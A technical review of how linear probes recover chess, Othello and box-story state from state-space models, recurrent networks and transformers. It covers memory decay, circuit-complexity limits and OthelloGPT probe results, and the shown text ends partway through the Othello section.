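# Reading board and entity state from state-space models, recurrent networks and transformers trained on the same data

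## Sequence models, their memory, and how a linear probe reads it

A sequence model is a neural network that reads a list of tokens, such as the words of a text or the moves of a game, and predicts each next token. The tokens often describe changes to a situation that is never described in full. A chess transcript, for instance, lists only moves, but the next move must be legal on the current board. State tracking means keeping a correct record of the situation as each new move or event arrives. Researchers have trained networks of quite different designs on the same games and stories, then examined the networks' internal numbers to find where they represent the state, if they do.

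*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses short stories about objects in boxes. In one story, an apple starts in Box 0, a peach in Box 1, and a clock and a jar in Box 2 (four other boxes play no part). Someone then puts a watch into Box 1, takes the jar out of Box 2 and moves the apple to Box 1. The story ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to supply the objects. The state at that point is the full list of contents: Box 0 is empty, Box 1 holds the peach, the watch and the apple, and Box 2 holds the clock. This list follows only from all the sentences together, and one event earlier it still had the apple in Box 0.

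In a board game the state is larger. Each of the 64 squares on a chessboard is empty or holds one of twelve pieces (six kinds in two colours), which gives 13 possibilities per square. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) adds whose turn it is, the remaining castling rights, any en passant capture and two move counters, for a total of 75 labels per position. Othello also uses 64 squares. Placing a disc flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line, so a disc's colour can depend on moves made long after it was placed.

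### How an earlier token reaches a later one

By the end of the box story, the word "peach" is many tokens back. To output it, the model needs some way to carry it forward.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, dates from a 1997 paper by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. It is a recurrent model: each layer keeps a memory of fixed size and passes it from one token to the next. At every token the layer overwrites part of this memory according to gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that it computes on the spot. The simplest rule of this type is

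h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t

where h_(t−1) is the old memory, x_t the new input and g_t the gate. With g_t near 0 the memory passes through unchanged and the token leaves no trace. With g_t near 1 the token replaces what was there. An LSTM has separate gates for erasing, writing and output, and computes them from the new input together with its own previous output. What it does with "moves the apple" can therefore depend on what its memory already holds. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a slimmer relative.

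Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, introduced the best-known state-space model (SSM), a recurrent model whose memory follows a linear rule. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the update of its successor, Mamba-2, as

h_t = α_t h_(t−1) + γ_t B_t x_t

y_t = C_t · h_t

Here α_t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old memory survives, γ_t B_t sets how the input enters, and C_t sets what the layer reads out of the memory as its output y_t. The layer computes all of these from the current input. Gu and Dao proved that in a special case, with one memory number per channel, Mamba's rule becomes exactly the gated rule above. Unlike an LSTM's gates, however, α_t does not depend on the old memory. This restriction applies layer by layer, because in the upper layers x_t already contains what the layers below have added. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill,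 Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves limits on what such models can compute.

Unrolling the rule shows that an old token's contribution to the memory shrinks by a factor of α at every later step. An Othello game lasts at most 60 moves. If α were 0.9 throughout, the first move's contribution would be down to about 0.2% of its original size by the last move; at 0.99, it would still be 55%. A Mamba layer therefore needs values of α very close to 1 to retain early moves. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, point out that the layer also passes information between tokens through a short convolution, which mixes in the last few inputs directly.

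Each attention layer of a transformer, the design behind most large language models, stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token so far, instead of keeping a running memory of this sort. At token t the layer forms a query from the current vector, compares it with all the stored keys, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. At "Box 1 contains the", it can read directly from the values stored for "peach" and "watch". Gu and Dao describe attention as a mechanism that does not compress its context at all, and the number of stored vectors grows with every token.

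Mamba's memory has a fixed size, but it can be large. *Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess*, by HaileyStormC, describes a chess-playing Mamba with a width of 512 and 32 memory numbers per channel. If each block doubles the width internally, as is usual in Gu and Dao's design, one layer carries 1,024 × 32 = 32,768 numbers from token to token. A transformer layer of the same width stores 1,024 numbers per token (512 for the key and 512 for the value), so it takes 32 tokens to store as many.

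### Recurrent memory and the residual stream

At each token, the layers of a transformer or a Mamba model all read from and add to one vector, the residual stream. If r is the stream entering a layer, the stream leaving it is r + F(r), where F is the function the layer computes. The residual stream passes from layer to layer at a single token, whereas recurrent memory passes from token to token within a layer.

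Nearly all the work on board and entity state probes the residual stream. *From States to Dynamics* (November 2026), which studies OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on random Othello games, still probes the stream after layer 5. Researchers do this partly for convenience, since every modern design has a residual stream, whereas Gu and Dao's fast implementation of Mamba never writes the full memory to the graphics card's main storage.

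A fair comparison also needs vectors from the same point in each model. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, compared a transformer, Mamba, Mamba-2, an LSTM and a GRU, and always took the stream immediately after each block. Mamba's code returns the block's output and the stream from before the block separately, and the correct vector is their sum. Saving only the returned stream gives the vector from one block earlier, and no error message appears. Jiang measured the relative distance between this vector and the correct one at 0.31 in the middle of the stack and over 0.90 at either end.

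For recurrent models, the convention of probing the stream has another drawback. In the chess Mamba above, the stream at one token has 512 numbers, and the memory of a single layer has 64 times as many. Only what C_t reads out at that token passes from the memory into the stream, so the memory could hold the complete board while a probe on the stream recovers half of it. Paulo and colleagues did work on the memory directly, in Mamba and in RWKV, another recurrent language model. They averaged the memories separately over examples with and without some behaviour. Adding the difference between the averages back in while the model ran changed how often the behaviour appeared. But this was a steering experiment, and their probes read the stream like everyone else's.

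### The linear probe

A linear probe is a very simple classifier that an experimenter trains on vectors from a finished model, whose own weights stay frozen. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used probes on transformers that had learned chess from transcripts alone. For one square at one layer the probe is

P = softmax(A W)

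A is the row of 512 numbers in the residual stream after that layer. W is a 512 × 13 table of weights, and training the probe adjusts only these weights. Multiplying A by W gives 13 scores, one for each possible content of the square. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The probe's answer is the most probable content. Reading a whole board takes 64 such probes per layer. Karvonen trained them on 10,000 games that the chess model had not trained on and tested them on 10,000 more. The best probes got 99.6% of squares right.

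The simplicity is deliberate. A linear probe can only weigh and add, and the board is not a linear function of the moves. So if a weighted sum recovers the board, the model has already done the harder part, whereas a bigger probe might be doing it by itself. (Whether the model then makes any use of what the probe finds takes other experiments to settle.)

Probe accuracy can depend heavily on several choices, including which layer is probed. Karvonen's 8-layer model peaked at layer 6, but the 16-layer model needed 12 layers to reach similar accuracy, so comparing them at layer 6 would have made the larger and ultimately more accurate model look worse. Researchers usually avoid this problem by plotting probe accuracy against layer, which is called a layer profile.

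The choice of token to probe also matters. In OthelloGPT's data every token is a complete move, so there is a definite board after each one. Karvonen's chess models read one character at a time, and halfway through "Nf3" it isn't clear which board a probe should find. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) therefore reads the board only at the full stops in the transcript. For the box stories, Tang and colleagues probe at the final "the" because other tokens in the question gave worse results.

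The choice of labels made the biggest difference to probe accuracy. Early work on OthelloGPT trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports an error of more than 20% for the linear ones. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the squares as mine, yours or empty, from the point of view of the player whose move it is, and accuracy rose above 99% from layer 4 onwards. Suppose the model marks "belongs to the current player" by a direction in its residual stream. Because Black and White take turns, the representation of a black disc points along that direction at one move and against it at the next, so no fixed set of weights for "black" fits both. In chess, Karvonen dealt with this by training one set of 64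 probes on White's moves and another on Black's.

A probe's accuracy should be compared with the score possible without any state tracking. With 13 classes, random guessing would get about 8% of chess squares right, but Karvonen's probes on an untrained network with random weights got 75%, so 75% is the baseline for the 99.6% score. In the box stories, a box holds at most three of 100 possible objects, so a probe that always answers "absent" is right at least 97% of the time. Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by also scoring only the objects that a story mentions.

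Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares probes with a stricter baseline than chance, which is 46% in Othello. Garg trained classifiers on summaries of the moves that record who placed each disc but not the flips. With black/white/empty labels, these classifiers got 80% of squares right and the linear probe on OthelloGPT's internals got 74%, so the probe's score is no evidence of a tracked board. With the relative labels, the probe got 99% and the classifiers got 81%. Garg calls the classifiers' score the floor and rescales each probe result as (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor). The ceiling in Othello is 1 because the moves determine the board, and the 74% becomes −0.30.

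### From one square to a whole board

Most of these percentages measure accuracy per square, which can be much higher than the share of boards a probe reads without any mistakes. If a probe gets 99.2% of squares right and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right on about 60% of boards (0.992^64). Under the same assumption, Karvonen's 99.6% would correspond to 77% of boards.

Real errors are not independent. A probe that misses a knight's move gets two squares wrong together, the one the knight left and the one it landed on. At 99.2% the average board has 0.51 wrong squares. Spread out so thinly that no board had more than one, they would spoil 51% of boards; piled up in the same few boards, they would spoil fewer than 1%. The per-square figure is therefore compatible with anything from 49% to 99% of boards being fully right, and somebody has to count. Walker and Lyons do.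 Their main measure is exact-state accuracy, the share of positions at which all 75 labels are correct. (Their models output the position directly, with no probe in between.)

### Two hypotheses about where the state will be

As Walker and Lyons describe it, a transformer can revisit earlier moves at every step, while a recurrent model has to compress them into a memory that it keeps updating. This suggests the hypothesis that a probe will find the full state at every step of a recurrent model, whether or not a question about it is coming. A transformer may instead leave information about the events at the tokens where they occur, and work out the state, or just the part a question needs, at the token where it is required. In the box story, a probe placed right after the apple moves should then find the contents of every box in a Mamba model. In a transformer, a probe should find little until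 "Box 1 contains the", and then only the contents of Box 1.

Tang and colleagues tested for these two possibilities in transformers by training two kinds of probe. "Global" probes predict which box, if any, holds each of 100 objects, while "local" probes predict only whether an object is in the box that the question names. If the global probes succeed, the model has kept a running record of every object, but if only the local probes succeed, it has waited for the question before working out what is in the box.

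Neither hypothesis follows from the architecture alone. A recurrent model could store the list of moves instead of the board, and its upper layers could work out the board afresh each time. Sixty Othello moves, each naming one of 60 squares, take about 354 bits, which fit easily in a memory of 32,768 numbers. A transformer has little chance to defer working out the board in Othello, because the legal moves at every turn depend on the whole board and the model is trained to predict a move at every turn. Mamba and a transformer could look much alike on such games for that reason alone. Deferral could show up in texts such as the box stories, which run on for a while before anything depends on the state.

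## What each architecture can in principle keep track of

A model's architecture does not settle where it will hold the state, but it does limit how a layer can change what it already holds. For Mamba, a single memory number is enough to show the limits:

h_t = a(x_t) h_(t−1) + b(x_t)

This is the Mamba-2 update from the previous section, with a in place of α_t and b for everything that the input adds. Neither a nor b depends on the old memory. Suppose a layer reserves a register, meaning one memory number or a small group of them, for each thing it has to remember, such as the contents of one square. A new event may then require the layer to overwrite a register, flip it, or copy it into another.

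### Overwriting, flipping and moving

A register is easy to overwrite. When the token "Nf3" arrives, the register for f3 needs a = 0, which wipes the old contents, and b equal to the code for a knight. At tokens unrelated to f3, it needs a = 1 and b = 0. Mamba computes a as e raised to a negative power, so a lies strictly between 0 and 1 but can come close to either end. With a = 0.01, one percent of the old contents remains, which hardly matters. In *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn showed that Mamba and its relatives, which they call non-negative SSMs, can handle every "star-free" language, roughly meaning any pattern that does not require counting in cycles.

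The layer also has to erase f3 while keeping the other 63 squares. Mamba can do this because it computes a separate step size for each channel, and the step size sets the factors in that channel. But in Mamba-2, as Lahoti and colleagues describe it, a single α_t multiplies every number in a block called a head, so a token cannot erase one square and keep another if both are stored in the same head.

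Flipping is harder, and the standard example is parity. The model reads a string of zeros and ones and reports after each digit whether the number of ones so far is odd (1) or even (0). *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) gives a solution with one memory number, h, which starts at 0. For a zero, a = 1 and b = 0, so h doesn't change. For a one, a = −1 and b = 1, so h becomes 1 − h. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, h takes the values 1, 0, 0, 1, which are correct at every step.

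Mamba cannot use this solution because its a is never negative. For example, suppose a = 0.5, b = 1 for each input of 1, and every input is 1. The memory goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and keeps rising towards 2, while the right answer alternates. After about 25 inputs, the steps are too small to change a 32-bit number. Grazzi and colleagues proved that, in finite precision, no linear recurrent model with a fixed number of layers, however large, can solve parity at every length if all its factors are real and non-negative.

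This limit applies to computing parity at every length. For shorter strings, a model could instead set a ≈ 1, count the ones, and learn which counts are odd. As the string grows, the count needs more bits and the readout has to learn a function that alternates more times, but a model might well manage a string of 60 digits. Othello games last at most 60 moves, so a Mamba model can probably compute whose turn it is. A layer also doesn't need to count how often a disc has flipped. A flipped disc always takes the colour of the player who has just moved, so the layer can simply overwrite the old colour, provided that the layers below have identified which discs flip.

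Moving a piece is the hardest of the three for Mamba. Walker and Lyons write chess moves in UCI notation, which gives only the starting square and the destination, as in "g1f3". Let u be the register for g1 and v the register for f3. The move requires

u_t = 0 and v_t = u_(t−1)

so the new v depends on the old u. Mamba's update is diagonal, meaning that each memory number gets multiplied by its own factor and never feeds into another. It can only compute v_t = a v_(t−1) + b, with a and b taken from the token "g1f3", and that token is the same whether a knight or a rook stood on g1. One layer therefore can't do it. Two layers can, sometimes: the lower layer reads u out into the residual stream, and the upper layer then receives both the move and the piece, so that overwriting suffices. But this works only if the lower layer had the right piece on g1 to begin with. If the piece had reached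 g1 by an earlier move, the lower layer needs help from a layer below it, and in this scheme each earlier move of the same piece costs another layer.

Notation therefore matters a lot. "Nf3" names the piece, so a layer can directly record a knight on f3, though it still has to compute which square the knight left. In a story, "moves the apple to Box 1" names the object, while "move the contents of Box A to Box B" does not.

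### Forgetting

Substituting the update into itself over and over gives the memory as a sum over all past tokens:

h_t = Σ_j [ a(x_(j+1)) × … × a(x_t) ] b(x_j)

The product in brackets is the shrinkage calculated in the previous section for a 60-move game. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) calculates that over 100 steps, a = 0.99 leaves about 37% of a contribution and a = 0.9 leaves about 0.002%. Keeping 90% over 1,000 steps requires a to be about 0.9999. The values a transformer stores do not shrink this way.

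A stored value can shrink and still be readable. If a register holds +1 for a white piece and −1 for a black one, a probe can read the colour from the sign until the value is too small to distinguish from the noise of everything else in memory. If the difference between a knight and a bishop is stored as a difference in size, the probe starts making errors much sooner.

In models whose update is not diagonal, memory can also decay more slowly than the powers of a suggest. Dadwal proved in *The Illusion of State* (a separate paper from the 2024 one with almost the same title) that memory in a linear SSM falls off like k^(m−1) ρ^k after k steps, where ρ is the largest factor and m is the size of a block of memory numbers that feed into one another. With m = 2 and ρ = 0.99, a contribution grows for about 100 steps before it shrinks. Mamba's update is diagonal, so m = 1 and the decay is ρ^k.

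*State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) used three state-tracking tasks to compare models that can make exact updates with models whose memory leaks. All the models trained on sequences of 16 steps. The two recurrent networks with exact updates stayed above 96% accuracy at every length up to 64. Accuracy fell with length for Mamba, and also for a transformer, which has no recurrent state to leak. At length 64, the leaky models and the transformer scored between 48% and 93%, depending on the task. Leaking memory is therefore only one reason why accuracy falls with length.

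### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Mamba can get around some one-layer limits by stacking layers, but *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, by Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, proves that it still cannot compute anything outside the circuit complexity class TC⁰. Earlier work had shown the same for transformers. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve at any input length, using a number of gates that grows only polynomially with that length, where a gate may check whether at least k of its inputs are on.

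The proof uses the sum above. Because Mamba's update is diagonal, each bracket is a product of ordinary numbers, and a fixed-depth circuit of this type can multiply or add n numbers. One layer therefore needs only a fixed depth, and so does any fixed number of layers. The proof uses numbers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for much higher precision, with the number of bits polynomial in the sequence length.

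Composing permutations of five objects ("Swap balls 1 and 3, then balls 3 and 5, and so on. Where is ball 5 now?") is one of the hardest problems in the class NC¹, where circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Almost everyone in the field believes NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer or Mamba model with a fixed number of layers can answer the ball question at every length.

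Chess in UCI notation is at least as hard, and the argument for this is rather fun. Put a black rook on a8, black queens on b8 to e8 and the white king on a1. To swap whatever stands on a8 and c8, Black plays a8a7, c8c6, a7c7, c6a6, c7c8 and a6a8, while White's king steps back and forth between a1 and b1. Queens can move like rooks, so these moves are legal whichever of the five pieces stand on the two squares, and the transcript looks the same in every case. Every permutation of five objects is a chain of swaps. A model that can always tell whether the rook is back on a8 has therefore solved the permutation problem. (The construction ignores the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw.)

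The theorem concerns the worst case at unlimited length. Real games last perhaps 80 plies (a ply is one move by one player) and rarely involve shuffling five pieces along the back rank, so the theorem doesn't rule out a Mamba model of ordinary depth tracking them. Merrill and colleagues also point out that standard notation may make the problem easier, and that some box stories are not hard in this sense. The theorem does imply that the number of layers must grow with the length of the hardest sequences. In Merrill and colleagues' experiments on permutations, both Mamba and the transformer needed more layers for longer sequences, and Mamba never needed more than the transformer and often needed fewer.

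LSTMs and simple recurrent networks do not have this limit. They apply a non-linear function at every update, and an LSTM's gates depend on the old memory, so what a layer writes into the f3 register can depend on what the g1 register holds. A single layer of a simple recurrent network can imitate any system with finitely many states. *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (Terzić, Hersche and colleagues, 2024) reports that such networks can also learn to do this in practice. Its best LSTM trained on permutation sequences of at most eight steps and then got every answer right on sequences of up to 500. These networks are slower to train, because nobody has an easy way to train a non-linear recurrence on all the tokens of a sequence in parallel. Linear SSMs exist largely to avoid this problem.

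### Richer linear updates

The recurrence can stay linear and still do more if a is a matrix that mixes registers and depends on the input. Terzić and colleagues give a general construction in which each possible state has its own number in memory, a 1 marks the current state, and each input selects a matrix that moves the 1 to the next state. This works for any finite system, but a chessboard would need one number per possible position. Using one register per square needs far less memory, and the designs below differ in what they can do with registers.

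Grazzi and colleagues made the smallest change. They replaced Mamba's factor s, which lies between 0 and 1, with 2s − 1, which lies between −1 and 1, so an update can flip the sign of a state entry. This raised Mamba's accuracy on parity from chance to perfect. Mamba still did poorly on permutations of five objects, as expected, because its update can't copy one entry to another.

Mamba-3 groups the numbers in its memory into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the input. It can track parity by rotating a pair 180° at every 1, and count modulo three by rotating it 120°, which multiplying by a real number cannot do. Grazzi and colleagues proved that counting modulo anything but a power of two requires some form of rotation. But rotations of the same pair commute, so a turn of 90° followed by one of 120° ends in the same place as the reverse, whereas the order of moves on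 a board usually matters. Terzić and colleagues proved that a single layer with a diagonal update, even one with rotations, can track only systems in which order is irrelevant. According to Jiang's summary, their proof assumes that the input does not control b, the term the layer adds to memory. Overwriting avoids the limit because it breaks this assumption. "Put a knight on f3" and "put a queen on f3" leave a different piece on the square depending on which comes last, and that difference comes entirely from b.

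DeltaNet, a linear recurrent model from a different line of work, does mix registers. Its memory H is a table with one row per register, and its update is

H_t = (I − β k kᵀ) H_(t−1) + β k vᵀ

where k is a vector of length 1 that works as an address, v is the new content, and β is between 0 and 1. If k points at the row for f3 and β = 1, the layer erases that row, writes v there, and leaves all other rows alone. Now let k point halfway between two rows, with 1/√2 in one place and −1/√2 in the other, and add nothing. With β = 1, both rows turn into their average. With β = 2, the two rows swap. Grazzi and colleagues made this second case possible by doubling the range of β.

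An ordinary chess move takes one swap. When a knight goes from g1 to an empty f3, the rows for g1 and f3 exchange contents. A capture takes one more step, because the swap leaves the captured piece in the row for g1 and the layer then has to erase it. *DeltaProduct* (2025) allows for such cases by applying several of these updates per token. Grazzi and colleagues proved that any rearrangement that moves k items takes at most k − 1 swaps. Since a quiet move needs only one, a single DeltaNet layer with enough rows could in principle keep track of the whole board through a long run of quiet moves. Training may not find this solution, but Walker and Lyons found that less expressive updates generally lower accuracy on randomly played chess games.

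### How a transformer builds up the state

A transformer can combine the effects of successive moves across its layers, though it has no memory to update. The effect of four moves is the effect of the first two followed by the effect of the last two. If one layer computes the combined effect of each pair of neighbouring moves, the next can combine pairs into groups of four, and the one after that can combine those into groups of eight.

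*Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound on the number of layers a transformer needs to track entities. It represents a story as a graph in which an arrow runs from one state to another if the second depends directly on the first. If the longest path has n arrows, a transformer needs at least log₂(n + 1) layers, rounded up. Suppose an apple starts in Box A, someone moves the contents of A to B, and someone then moves the contents of B back to A. The path has two arrows, so the transformer needs at least two layers. A chain of 31 moves requires at least five. The proof relies on each layer doubling the length of path that can be covered. If L layers can connect a state with the 2^L − 1 states next to it on the path, one more layer can join two such stretches and connect the state with 2^(L+1) − 1 others.

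The bound assumes that a layer can connect two states only if one depends directly on the other. Fagnou and colleagues compare this to a linked list, where each cell stores only the location of the next. They acknowledge that a large model might gather the whole sequence at once and process it afterwards, though they did not observe this. Such a shortcut clearly exists for some problems, such as parity, which forms a chain as long as the string but which a transformer can in principle solve with a fixed number of layers by counting ones. The bound is best read as applying to methods that follow a chain link by link, rather than to every method.

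Their tests fit that reading. In one, each token pointed to a token in the previous block, forming chains of up to 15 links, for which the bound is four layers. Transformers with one to five layers scored 50%, 78%, 91%, 98.5% and 100%. In the other, stories contained up to 31 operations, all described without naming objects, as in "move the contents of Box B to Box F". Two layers got all the boxes right in 59% of stories, four in 94% and five in 97%. Accuracy does not change sharply at five layers, presumably because many of the stories were short and few had a chain close to 31 links. Chain length also depends on how many times a given object moves, not on the number of tokens, so a long story in which each object moves once is easy.

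### Which algorithm do trained transformers use?

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for this doubling inside trained transformers. They fine-tuned language models, mostly the 12-layer Pythia-160M, on a million sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects, training them to give the resulting arrangement after every permutation. For each of four possible algorithms, they predicted the results a linear probe for the current arrangement should give.

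A sequential algorithm composes one more permutation per layer. At layer l a probe should be right on the first l tokens out of 100, so the layer profile rises in a straight line and a 12-layer model never gets past the twelfth token. A parallel algorithm finishes in a fixed number of layers, so the profile jumps to 100% early. This is possible for three objects, but not for five if the usual belief about TC⁰ is right. The associative algorithm is the doubling scheme. After layer l, the vector at a token contains the combined effect of the last 2^l permutations, so the probe should be right on the first 2^l tokens, which means 16 at layer 4, 64 at layer 6 and all 100 at layer 7. A variant, which Li and colleagues call parity-associative, quickly computes whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the answers, and uses doubling to find the right one among the rest.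 With this variant, a probe for odd or even should reach 100% in the early layers while the probe for the full arrangement is still climbing.

Li and colleagues found only the associative algorithm and its parity variant. Probe accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth in all the models, and in the parity variant the odd-or-even probe succeeded at much earlier layers than the other probe. A second experiment gave consistent results. They changed the first permutation in a sequence, then restored the model's original internal vectors for the opening part of the sequence at a chosen layer to see whether the original answer returned. At higher layers, restoring longer opening parts made no difference, as expected if the final token had already absorbed them. No model used the parallel solution that exists for three objects. Li and colleagues note that these signatures are necessary but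 not sufficient for identifying an algorithm, so a model might be doing something messier that produces the same signatures.

Which of the two algorithms a model learned depended on both its design and chance. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, and for some models the order of the training data alone could determine which one they learned. Models with the plain associative algorithm tended to do better on sequences longer than those in training. In both groups, accuracy stayed near perfect up to about the training length, then dropped steeply.

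Halfway through the layers, a late token encodes the combined effect of the last 16 moves, not the board itself. A probe for the board will fail there, although the model has already done much of the computation needed to work out the board state.

### What to expect from the probes

An LSTM can hold the full state in its first layer, so probe accuracy could be high from that layer on, though training may spread the work across layers. In a Mamba model, information given directly in the tokens should be readable in early layers, and information copied from elsewhere on the board should appear later. Pieces that have moved more often should therefore become readable at later layers. In a transformer that follows the doubling scheme, accuracy should depend on position in the sequence. At layer 4, the board should be readable for the first 16 moves and not much beyond, which can be tested by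 splitting probe accuracy by move number. Under this scheme, 60 Othello moves take six layers, but linear probes on OthelloGPT passed 99% at layer 4, so that model probably does not compose the whole game this way. Most squares may depend on only a few of the moves.

The theory is less informative about which tokens show the state, and it rules out neither hypothesis from the previous section. It does imply that a transformer that defers the computation until the question has to follow the whole chain in the layers remaining at that token. The models that Li and colleagues trained could not defer it, because they had to give the arrangement after every permutation.

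The architectures should differ most clearly over long distances in the sequence. Suppose a knight reaches f3 early in a chess game and stays there for 80 plies. A transformer has to trace only one move to identify it, so the knight should stay easy to read. In a Mamba layer with a = 0.99, the knight's contribution to memory has decayed to 45%, and the probe should start to make mistakes on it. For a piece that has just made its tenth move, the decay is negligible, but both models need extra layers to identify it. Plotting errors against the time since a square last changed, and separately against the number of moves its piece has made, would show which of the two problems a model has. On sequences longer than any in training, Mamba's accuracy should decline gradually, a transformer's should hold steady and then drop sharply, and that of an LSTM that has learned the exact update should change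 very little.

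## Othello: transformers and Mamba trained on the same random games

Othello starts with four discs in the centre of the board, white on D4 and E5 and black on E4 and D5. Black moves first. Each move puts a disc on an empty square, and it is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's own. All the trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move passes, and the transcript does not record the pass.

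If a game begins D3, C3, C4, Black's disc on D3 traps D4 against D5, so D4 turns black. White's disc on C3 then traps D4 against E5 and turns it white. Black's disc on C4 traps D4 against E4 and turns it black again. D4 has changed colour three times in three moves, though it appears nowhere in the transcript. Whether the third move flips D4 depends on what the second move did to it, which depends on the first. Chains like this can run through a whole game, and they make the board hard to track.

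### The training task

Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues (not the Li and colleagues who studied permutations) trained the original OthelloGPT in 2023. It is a transformer with 8 layers, a residual stream of 512 numbers and about 25 million parameters. They trained it on 20 million games in which both sides picked random legal moves, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. Its vocabulary is the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc.

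In randomly played games, each of the K legal moves comes next with probability 1/K, so the best possible prediction gives 1/K to every legal move and zero to the rest. There is no strategy to imitate, so the model only has to find the legal moves. This requires the board state at every token, or at least as much of it as determines which moves are legal.

The model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, according to lecture slides from Heidelberg University. When Li, Hopkins and colleagues left a quarter of all possible games out of the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model cannot have been reproducing memorised games. A version trained on about 140,000 championship games had an error rate of 5.17%. *From States to Dynamics*, by Cao, Hindupur and Ba, cites a further weakness of the championship version, which can predict a move after one opening but reject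 it after another that leads to the same board. Most later work uses the random games.

### The board inside the transformer

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Their linear probes did badly, so they switched to small two-layer networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that these nonlinear probes got 1.7% of squares wrong on the trained OthelloGPT and 26.2% on an untrained one. OthelloGPT clearly encoded the board state, but apparently not in a form that a linear probe could read.

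Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* then showed that the model does represent the board linearly, once discs are labelled "mine" or "yours" relative to the player to move. With these labels, a disc's label changes after each move unless the disc is flipped. In the opening D3, C3, C4, for example, every move flips the disc on D4. At the start it is white and Black is to move, so it is "yours". After D3 it is black and White is to move, so it is still "yours", and it stays "yours" after C3 and C4. The disc on E5 is never flipped, so it goes from "yours" to "mine" to "yours" to "mine".

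Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own 8-layer model on random games and fitted linear probes with both sets of labels. The table gives the percentage of squares the probes got right after each layer.

| Layer | Black / white / empty | Mine / yours / empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
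| 4 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

With the relative labels, accuracy passes 99% at the fifth layer. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, reports almost the same accuracy profile across layers for the original OthelloGPT (its "layer 4" is the fifth, since numbering starts at 0). With the absolute labels, accuracy does not change with depth.

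How good these probe accuracies look depends a good deal on the baseline. Nanda and his co-authors also fitted a linear probe to a transformer with random weights, and the probe got 34% to 37% of squares right, about what random guessing among three labels would give. That baseline is suspiciously easy to beat, since naming the most common content of each square at each move number gets 61.8%. Garg's floor of 81% is stricter still. On Garg's rescaled measure, the 90.8% after the first layer becomes about 0.5 and the 99.1% after the fifth becomes about 0.95.

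The first layer does well because part of the board state is easy to compute. Apart from the four centre squares, a square is occupied exactly when its token has appeared in the transcript, and attention can look that up directly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg tested a probe that only separates empty from occupied squares. It was right 76.8% of the time on the vector entering the first layer and 98.9% of the time after that layer's attention step. They also found attention heads that look only at the current player's past moves, and others that look only at the opponent's. So after one layer the model can represent which squares are filled and which player filled them, but the flips still have to be computed.

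Results from small models fit this account. Hazineh and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and about 95% of its predicted moves were legal, compared with over 99% for the larger models. Probes on it recovered about as much of the board as probes on the first layer of the 4-layer and 8-layer models. But editing the decoded board changed the deeper models' moves and not the one-layer model's, so a model may not use the board that a probe can recover from it.

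The finding holds for other transformers and other rules. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven transformer language models on Othello and recovered board features with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled boards. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on several variants of the game, some with changed rules. Linear probes again recovered "mine", "yours" and "empty" in each variant, but they were less accurate at early layers and in models that had learned more than one variant.

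The standard probe treats all 64 squares as unrelated, so it needs 512 × 64 × 3 = 98,304 weights. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) observe that squares and colours are separate concepts and build their probe from the two.

### Accuracy by move number

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg took positions from every stage of the game and found the earliest layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right, and the earliest layer at which the model's predictions, decoded at that layer, contained exactly the legal moves. If the model works out the board and then uses it to find the legal moves, the board should come first. It does in the first half of the game, but from about move 30 onwards the legal moves sometimes come first, and this happens more often as the game goes on. Averaging over whole games hides this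 change. In some positions, the probes don't get the full board right at any layer.

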